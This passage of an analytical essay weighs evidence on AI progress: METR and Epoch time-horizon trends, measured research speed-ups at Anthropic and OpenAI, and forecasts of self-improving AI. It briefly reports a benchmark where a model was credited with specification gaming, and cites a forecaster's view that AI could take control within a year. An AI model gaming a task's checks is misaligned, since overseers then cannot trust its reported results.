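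The doubling time keeps shrinking on a hyperbola, but on Epoch's two lines it shrinks only once, when reasoning models arrive. METR's estimates look more like the two lines. In January it found that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, so the doubling time has apparently stopped falling. This is only mild evidence against a hyperbola, because the periods overlap and the tasks changed. The January change of tasks alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Epoch also found that several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines.

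Epoch's results are no evidence against an S-curve, because none of the eight curves it tested levels off. The slowest was a single straight line, and only those made of two lines could bend downward. These curves were a sensible choice for Epoch's question, which was whether progress had accelerated.

The acceleration may also be narrow. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can easily train models by rewarding correct answers. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it had little chance of detecting any.

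METR's November update provides similar evidence. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI could therefore keep improving exponentially in one kind of work while improving much more slowly in another.

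### Unequal doublings

METR's chart gives the same height to every doubling of the time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether each doubling also reflects an equal gain in ability. They used the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task is for AI. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take to do the task, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

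Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's did, but they do not challenge the exponential trend. The flat stretch mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4. When they plotted each model's rescaled estimated ability instead of its horizon, the points almost matched METR's.

The conversion from time to difficulty could matter more in future. Suppose that week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for AI. A model that had just mastered the week-long tasks would need little more ability to do the month-long ones, and its horizon would jump about fourfold. If difficulty rose steeply over that range instead, the horizon could stall while ability kept improving. A fitted curve might look like a runaway in the first case and a plateau in the second. Ord's infinite time horizon is an extreme example of this problem. The tasks that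 Nguyen and Fithian analysed end at about 30 hours, so we can't tell from them which case is more likely.

METR also knows least about its longest tasks. In January it had measured how long people take to complete only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the rest. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to measure the model's horizon, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

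As hard tasks ran short, estimates of models' time horizons depended more on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) describes a correction that lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for older models less.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If people actually took twice as long on every task, all the horizons would double and the doubling time would stay the same.

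If METR's most skilled testers worked on the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the chart would understate how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check for this bias.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranks the S-curve paper first among premature forecasts of a plateau. He accepts that every exponential levels off eventually, but sees no reason for it to do so just when someone analyses it. Energy forecasters made this mistake with solar power, predicting year after year that installations were about to level off.

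Alexander thinks the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what drives it. For a trend nobody understands, he falls back on *Lindy's law*, which predicts that it will last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that is *a* years old has an *a*/(*a* + *s*) chance of lasting at least another *s* years. He dates rapid AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old, so it has a 50% chance of lasting at least another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

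Alexander's rule is useful against the habit of expecting a plateau next year, but its answer depends heavily on the starting date, which is the last time the trend changed shape. On Epoch's evidence, that was in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. If the count starts in September 2024, the trend is just over two years old, and the rule gives it a 47% chance of ending within two more years.

Ten more doublings at the current pace would take three years and turn a work week into about 20 years of work. The chance that the trend lasts another three years is 70% if it began in 2019 and 43% if it began in 2024.

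The rule also assumes that people ask about a trend at a random point in its lifetime, but they usually take an interest when it becomes dramatic, which may be unusually close to its end.

The 1960 population forecast shows that the rule can go badly wrong. The hyperbolic trend then seemed to go back to the time of Christ, so the rule would have given it less than a 2% chance of breaking by about 1993, yet it had broken by then. Counting from 1700, when the steep part of the curve began, would have raised the estimate to 11%. One failure can't refute a rule about odds, but a rule based only on how long a trend has lasted leaves out evidence such as the falling birth rate.

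Alexander argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some frightening level of ability should either offer a model of what drives progress or explain why they reject the default. That is fair to someone who predicts a plateau on a particular date, but less fair to a skeptic who only doubts a runaway, because Lindy's law doesn't support a runaway either. An exponential that continues never becomes vertical, and a trend that changes shape can speed up or slow down.

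### How late a plateau would show

Modis's comparison of an exponential with an S-curve shows how hard a plateau is to see in advance. The exponential is 11% higher when the S-curve is a tenth of the way to its ceiling, and it isn't twice as high until the halfway point. Since a single time horizon estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two, a slowdown might not stand out until AI was about halfway to its ceiling.

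Curve fitting can therefore show that progress sped up in the past and rule out a ceiling that models have already passed, but it can't find one that is still far above the data. It is reasonable to expect the current doubling time to hold for another few months, but the same data are compatible with a ceiling ten or a thousand times higher than today's horizons, and with no ceiling at all.

Fitting time horizons against release dates also can't explain why they grow, because different causes could produce the same line on METR's chart. Horizons might be doubling every few months because better AI makes the next improvement easier, which could lead to a runaway. They might equally be doubling because companies spend far more each year on problems that keep getting harder, much as chip density followed a steady exponential for decades while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. In that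 case, growth will slow when spending does.

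## Measured speed-ups in AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders can't tell whether better AI or bigger budgets are driving a laboratory's progress. METR investigated Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 15% to 30% this year.

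### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staffing and spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key employees. METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the last year's progress would have taken about two years. METR's overall estimate was less certain than the index alone would suggest, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

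According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), the new trend on METR's chart is 29 points a year, which makes the old one about 15. Each doubling of software efficiency adds roughly the same number of points, so a steady rise in the index means exponential growth in efficiency. METR therefore found a shift from one exponential to a faster one, which is still far from a vertical curve.

The finding depends partly on models the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Before METR added new unreleased models, Anthropic had published a speed-up of 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The unreleased models rule out a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived followed by progress at the old pace, a pattern that could fit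 the public models alone. However, dprkay found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the data quite well.

METR is confident that computing power did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic trains its models with more compute every year, but the growth in compute did not speed up. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

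METR also saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is a problem for skeptics who expect a shortage of experiments to hold research back, because METR had much better data than the 27 yearly observations behind the published estimates. But METR isn't confident in its conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

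### Redactions, easy checking and a slow start

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That motive is reasonable, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself says often had several plausible interpretations.

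The index also favours well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it would hardly register slower progress at choosing research directions.

Another weakness is that the baseline, Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 20 points a year instead of 15, the same 29 points would be a speed-up of only 1.45 times. METR says it may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical effects.

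Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them and rarely contributes entirely on its own, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. McCandlish agreed that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. So Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace with people still in charge of the research.

Anthropic's existing policy promises extra precautions if progress becomes twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

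### Eight times the code, less than twice the progress

In informal Slack polls in October, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. The company was progressing only twice as fast, which may seem odd if the employees were right.

Thomas Kwa of METR had explained most of such a gap in July, starting from a different figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output is then

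output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

Producing eight times as much code multiplies this by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Thinking, planning and discussing results take as long as before, so they limit the overall speed-up.

Research also needs compute, which doesn't increase just because researchers produce more. Kwa used a rough formula from Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45. With compute unchanged, 2.8 times the labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast. The table applies the same two steps to other increases in code.

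| Increase in code | Increase in each researcher's output | Increase in the pace of research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12.4 times | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 154 times | 12.4 times | 4.0 times |

So even if the polls were accurate, Anthropic's research would be slightly less than four times as fast. The last row shows why doubling the pace a second time would be much harder than the first, unless AI starts taking over the other half of the work.

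When a researcher produces eight times as much code, the estimated gain in their overall output depends little on how easily coding can replace other work. If it replaces other work poorly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, AI must have made an hour of coding about 23 times as productive, while researchers cut coding to 17% of their time. Each researcher's output then rises 2.75-fold. With an elasticity of 3, an hour of coding needs to be only 4.2 times as productive, because researchers now spend 95% of their time on it, and output rises 3.07-fold.

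Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In an earlier METR experiment, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task, though with a wide margin of error. Adjusting for this reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4, as in the first row of the table. Researchers may also write programs they would never have bothered with before. For this reason, METR (2026) distinguished speed from value in a May survey, since someone who finishes ten trivial extra tasks has sped up without adding much. Kwa allowed for such problems and estimated a gain of about 2.5 times per researcher, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

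METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence. In one of its experiments, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. But Kwa's estimate fits METR's later finding fairly well. By Greenblatt's formula, raising the company's pace to 1.7 times requires a gain of about 2.6 times per researcher. The agreement is only approximate, because Kwa used lines of code from the spring and METR's published estimate uses test scores up to October. Still, large individual gains are clearly compatible with a modest company-wide gain.

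### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has published a more direct measure, the success rate of its agents on real research tasks. Up to July, the agents could reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. Ramez Naam's doubts about METR's chart rest on figures of this kind. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March.

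These figures conflict less than they appear to. If success falls with task length as in the earlier example of METR's curve, where β is 0.7, agents that complete 80% of 15-minute tasks should complete about 25% of three-hour tasks, which is close to the March result. With the same β, the October result implies 80% success on tasks of about 40 minutes and 50% on those of about two and a half hours.

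In METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, roughly 15 times as long. Some gap is expected, because real research tasks depend on other people's code, unclear goals and unwritten knowledge. But the size of this gap is one more reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of project an agent can take over.

Results differed by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If a project needs both kinds of work, people will still have to do much of the second. How researchers choose tasks for the agents could also distort the trend. As researchers come to trust the agents more, they may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement, or they may learn which tasks to keep for themselves, which would exaggerate it.

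OpenAI has also released data on pretraining, the early stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed how well OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The measure, log-perplexity, is lower when predictions are better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At the new rate, the models improve as much in about seven weeks as they used to in a year.

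A sevenfold faster fall in prediction error is hard to dismiss, but its cause is unclear from the number alone. Larger training runs, better data or a new training method could all lower the error, and either people or AI agents could have come up with the method. The faster fall also needn't mean sevenfold faster progress on useful tasks.

### A step up or the start of a runaway

The evidence from Anthropic strongly suggests that AI is now speeding up the development of better AI. But growth runs away only if AI keeps adding research faster than new ideas get harder to find, and a doubled rate alone can't show that.

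Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with each faster round of research producing AI that speeds up the next. A naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's measurement doesn't establish that the acceleration will compound, because it shows one change of slope and compounding requires a series of them.

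The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The best scores on the ordinary Epoch index started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Almost all of that change came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company's pace has therefore doubled once, at different times, and the pace of the leading models has not doubled twice. Anthropic's speed-up may be the same effect of large-scale training for reasoning, a year or so later. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents weren't good enough then.

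This is a serious alternative, and it weakens the argument that only AI could explain such a lasting change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the earlier break to April 2024 and finds that progress was nearly twice as fast in the two years after it as in the two years before. A new training method can evidently steepen the trend for a long time. But nostalgebraist lacks evidence that Anthropic's training changed in late 2025 in the way this explanation requires, and METR, which saw much of the relevant data, still attributed most of the *present* speed-up to AI.

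Diminishing returns also make a permanent step up in pace harder to explain than it looks. Suppose that r is 1 and λ is 0.5 in the research equation, and that growing staff and compute hold software progress at a steady pace of 1 per year. If a new method suddenly doubles that pace, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and after a year the pace has fallen to about 1.4 times the old one. A year at nearly twice the old pace therefore suggests that something kept adding to the boost, or that ideas in AI are getting harder to find more slowly than this example assumes. Improving AI assistants are an obvious candidate for the first explanation, but a series of human discoveries could have had the same effect.

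The loop may still be too weak to sustain itself. Under the test Cunningham and colleagues proposed, each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15% if r is 1, or about 8% if r is 1.89, the estimate for language models. Suppose that Anthropic's index has the same scale, that the polls are right about the twelvefold gain, and that AI was useless to researchers 29 points earlier. The gain then averages about 9% per point, which is enough if r is 1.89 but well short if r is 1. The last two assumptions push this estimate up, so the true average is probably smaller, though the latest points may have brought larger gains than the early ones.

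The most useful new evidence would be another year of the same index. If the pace rose in a single step and now stays constant, Anthropic's models would gain about 29 points in the next 12 months. If the pace instead doubled again smoothly over that year, they would gain about 42. After six months the two paths would be less than three points apart, and one unusually strong model could hide the difference.

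The timing of changes at different companies would also help show whether AI assistance is the cause. If it is, progress should speed up again some months after researchers start to use each much better model. A new training method would more likely speed up each company's progress only once. OpenAI already had its speed-up in 2024, so if its faster pretraining leads to a second one in general test scores, nostalgebraist's explanation will look much weaker.

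Revenue is a poorer guide, although it covers more than easily checked tasks. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth speeds up even if neither company grows faster.

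Another useful measure would be how much of the research AI completes without people. While AI mainly assists, the time researchers spend planning and checking limits each further gain, as in Kwa's calculation. OpenAI could repeat its task measurements every few months with the same mix of tasks, and include the work that researchers now keep for themselves. If success rose on monitoring but stayed near 25% on the harder coding, the human share of the work would become the main limit on progress. If agents also began to choose good experiments on their own, that limit would start to disappear, and the supply of compute and the difficulty of new ideas would matter more.

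## Ramez Naam's forecast: autonomous self-improvement without a runaway

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He estimates that the loop in which AI helps to improve AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

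The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, introduces Naam as a techno-optimist who foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. He also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

### Five types of self-improvement

METR (2026) notes that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from a model's abilities to its own improvement. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself fully autonomously.

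Naam divides this range into five types. In type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. AI becomes increasingly autonomous in types 2 to 4, but the returns to research still diminish. In type 5, those returns increase, and self-improvement runs away to superintelligence. More autonomy alone wouldn't bring about that change in returns.

By September, Naam saw real progress on types 1 and 2, because AI was helping researchers and engineers, and powerful models could train and improve smaller ones. He had seen no clear evidence of type 3, although the Chinese company Alibaba had just made strong claims about it. He had certainly seen no evidence of type 4. According to figures Anthropic released, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks but completed none autonomously.

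METR later found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but this classification holds because people there still ran the research. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that Anthropic has told prospective investors it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." A company could meet that definition with type 1 alone.

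### Real research against benchmarks

Much of Naam's doubt comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. Working without help, OpenAI's models completed only 86% of the shortest tasks, those that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a project had 20 such steps and a failure at any one of them ruined it, an agent that succeeded at each step 86% of the time would finish the project 5% of the time. Real agents do better because they can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but fully autonomous research would require them to complete such tasks one after another for weeks or months.

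Naam compared OpenAI's 15-minute horizon, at 80% success, with what benchmarks would predict. He used Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a five-point gain on its capabilities index roughly doubles METR's time horizon. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol should have managed tasks of about four hours at the same success rate, and GPT-6 Astra tasks of about 11 hours. These are 16 and 44 times as long as OpenAI's figure. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research, had also forecast about 11 hours for July 2026. Naam accepts that the tasks differ, but thinks the gap is far too large for that difference alone to explain.

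The gap is good evidence that agents couldn't yet run a research project, but weak evidence about how quickly they will learn to. METR's latest figure for its own tasks is a doubling every 3.6 months. If horizons on real research grew at that rate, they would close the sixteenfold gap, which is four doublings, in a little over 14 months and the 44-fold gap in about 20. They may well grow more slowly. Up to July, OpenAI's 15-minute figure had hardly moved from its average for the year, which supports Naam, though the October results on longer tasks were much better.

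### 124 times the tokens

The same records contain an example of diminishing returns. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, so token counts roughly measure how much work they do. Naam reports in his October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, that token use per researcher at OpenAI had risen 124-fold, while experiments per researcher had risen only 1.6-fold. OpenAI (2026) says that its median researcher went from modest use of coding agents at the start of the year to more than $600 worth a day by mid-August.

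If the number of experiments rises as a fixed power of the number of tokens, that power is about 0.1, so doubling the experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens.

This comparison probably understates the agents' contribution. Researchers also use them to write tools and check results, and a well-chosen experiment counts the same as a pointless one. The number of experiments also depends on the supply of chips, which agents can't increase by writing more text. The 1.6 may reflect a shortage of compute more than weakness in the agents. But a shortage of compute would hold the loop back just as much while it lasted.

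Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* had reached a similar position in March. It accepts that models will become central to their own development, but expects more repetition and waste as companies add agents and compute. It also borrows the "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder.

Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report has weakened that argument more than the others. According to Hyperdimensional, some skeptics replied that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. That fits Naam's claim that progress keeps getting more expensive, but it doesn't explain why progress sped up, since METR found that compute had not started growing faster.

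### How weak is the loop?

Naam calls the figure of five to ten times a "tentative calibration," and his chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. Their numbers imply a much smaller gap. They estimate that each point on the Epoch index increases research effort by about 9%. The loop needs 15% if r is 1, so it is too weak by a factor of less than two. For it to be five to ten times too weak, each point would have to add only about 1.5% to 3%.

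OpenAI's experiments could produce a figure of that size. Cunningham and colleagues measured the gain at Anthropic over 16 points of progress. If research effort had risen only 1.6-fold over those points, each would have added about 3%, a fifth of what the loop requires. Naam may have derived the range another way, so it is safest to treat it as his own unverified estimate.

METR's later evidence leads to a similar result. If AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level over the last year's 29 points, each point would have added a little under 2%. The loop would then be nearly eight times too weak if r is 1, and about four times too weak if r is 1.89. The true gain in effort was probably somewhat larger, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

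The estimates differ mainly because the 9% comes from engineers' estimates of their own productivity, which rises much more than a company's overall pace. The loop depends on that overall pace, so Naam's range looks more realistic than the 9% for 2026.

It is much less informative about a laboratory without human researchers. If AI supplied all the research labour, and each extra agent contributed as much as the last, doubling software efficiency would double the research effort on the same chips. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so each point would raise effort by roughly the 15% that the loop needs. Full automation could close the whole gap if experiments didn't slow the agents down. To show that type 4 wouldn't turn into type 5, Naam also has to argue that extra agents contribute less and less.

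### A million agents

Naam makes that argument in his October essay. Forecasts of an explosion often assume that many artificial researchers are nearly as good as many human ones. Naam notes that in Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. In a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

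In the experiments Naam reviewed, larger teams of agents solved many problems faster, but they helped much less on harder problems. The clearest evidence suggested logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, doubling the number of agents always adds the same amount of output, so going from a million agents to two million helps only as much as going from one to two.

Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of agents and makes the next doubling need 1.44 times as much research (r = 1.89), and the first doubling takes a year. The table compares agents whose output grows in proportion to their number with agents whose output grows only with the logarithm of their number.

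| Doubling of efficiency | Proportional returns (months) | Logarithmic returns (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Third | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| Fourth | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Fifth | 3.3 | 10.4 |
| Sixth | 2.3 | 12.5 |

With proportional returns, the progress curve becomes vertical after about 43 months. With logarithmic returns, progress speeds up for a while, but by the sixth doubling it is slower than at the start. The first two doublings are identical in both cases, so early acceleration would fit either one.

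Whether these returns apply to AI research depends on how much of the work can be split into separate problems. A thousand agents working on the same proof will mostly repeat one another's work, but they may not if each tests a different training method. Naam accepts that output on independent tasks can grow in proportion to the number of agents. But he argues that a self-sustaining loop would probably need new concepts, which parallel agents seem much less useful for finding.

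The experiments may also understate what newer agents can do. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to pursue goals together. Earlier attempts at cooperation relied on rigid hierarchies and did not work well. The article suggests that swarms could become a new way to turn computing power into better results, at least up to a point, though they may be prone to groupthink.

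OpenAI's best-known swarm used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents worked for 88 hours, which adds up to about a century of work for a single agent. Naam points out that the number of agents OpenAI ran doesn't show how many it needed. Finding out what the last 9,000 contributed would require running 1,000 agents on the same problem.

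### Mathematics as a test

Naam thinks *narrow superintelligence*, meaning abilities far beyond any human's but only in some kinds of work, already exists in games. He expects it in fields that are easy to verify, where software can generate unlimited practice problems and check answers almost perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world. Chess, Go, formal mathematics and parts of programming qualify, but understanding what people want from a program doesn't.

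In 2026, AI did at least as well in mathematics as Naam's account would predict. In early December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. AI became superhuman in much of mathematics while people at OpenAI and Anthropic still had to set the direction of AI research, much as the distinction between verifiable fields and others implies.

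The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that machines mostly search and people supply the concepts. Naam named proofs and counterexamples as AI's strongest areas. Persistent search might find counterexamples, since a single case can disprove a conjecture. But djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

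Some of the proofs also contained new ideas. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems computers can't solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said the proof invented a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*. The origin of the Navier–Stokes method is less clear. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

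So AI can find new concepts, at least when a computer can check whether they work. This weakens Naam's case, because he relies on breakthroughs being rare. However, a new construction inside a proof may not be the kind of breakthrough he means. He notes that today's models need far more training data than people do and struggle to learn reliably from experience. A solution to either problem would be a new way of building AI, and nobody could confirm it with a proof checker.

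### Patel's reply

Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to advance AI research as it has advanced mathematics, partly because machines can practise both and check their answers. By his account, models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. In the passages that Noahpinion quotes, he also credits AI's success in mathematics to extreme persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, which together let it find many results that were within easy reach. He expects both strengths to work just as well on AI research.

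Patel also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on. If AI became good at mathematics through practice, it could then make its own practice material for everything else.

One small piece of AI research already works much as he describes. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which models had to shorten the training of an image-recognition network while keeping its accuracy at 94%. A computer can check the score, a single number, in seconds. The models started from the fastest known method, which took 1.98 seconds on one chip. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on it, even though Fable, a newer model from Anthropic, cut the 1.98 seconds by 7.6% in the best of its five runs. The testers gave the two older models an easier starting point.

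The same test shows two ways AI research differs from mathematics. Fable's gain over the previous record was smaller than the 22.2% by which that record had beaten its predecessor. Two results can't establish a trend, but these are consistent with diminishing returns. The title also credits Fable with "specification gaming," which means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. A proof that passes a proof checker does prove the stated theorem, whereas a fast training run may have exploited a loophole in the test.

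Checking results also takes far more resources when the question is bigger. To learn whether a new architecture works at the largest scale, a laboratory may have to train a very large model. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research that takes few resources to verify, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures. The easily checked improvements may also be limited in size. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, perfect code can only double its speed.

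Even in mathematics, only some of the work is easy to verify. When Patel interviewed Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, they discussed how it can take a century to verify a conceptual breakthrough. A computer can check a proof at once, but mathematicians may need generations to learn whether a new definition or theory was worth having. It also takes time to learn whether a research direction in AI was a good choice, though a wrong one usually becomes clear within years.

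Patel seems right that a large part of AI research resembles mathematics, including much of the work that laboratories already give to agents, but that doesn't mean the whole field will follow the same course. AI can complete a proof without being able to choose the next conjecture, whereas a self-improvement loop stops if any necessary part of it stops. But AI doesn't have to choose research directions as well as the best human if it can try far more of them. That would require more chips for experiments, so the disagreement again depends on compute.

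### 2030 or 2040

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He changed his forecast in large part because of the speed of progress in mathematics.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published the same month, he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert.

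If an explosion before 2029 led quickly to full automation, it would account for 20 of the 50 percentage points that Erdil assigns to the years up to 2040. Those 20 points average about ten a year over the next two years, while the remaining 30 average fewer than three a year after that. On this reading, Erdil thinks the loop may well take off soon, and that if it doesn't, people will have to automate the rest of the work much more slowly.

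Patel and Erdil are forecasting slightly different events, so both dates could turn out to be right. A machine could match the best surgeon's knowledge in 2030 while hospitals still lacked the robots to perform surgery. They disagree mainly about how quickly skill in easily checked work will spread to everything else.

Other forecasts are shorter still. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. thezvi also reports that Paul Christiano, who had told Felten that growth rates could rise a long way before reaching a limit, now thinks AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months. Many of these forecasts became shorter after METR's report on Anthropic. thezvi welcomes the change but thinks much of it was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. The sudden run of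 shorter forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, since many of the forecasters were reacting to the same report.

Naam sees no evidence of a sudden explosion "anytime soon." His view is compatible with Erdil's median, and even with machines that do AI research on their own arriving in the 2030s. If such machines arrived by 2028 and progress then kept speeding up without growth in compute, that would be strong evidence against his view.

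### Superhuman without an explosion

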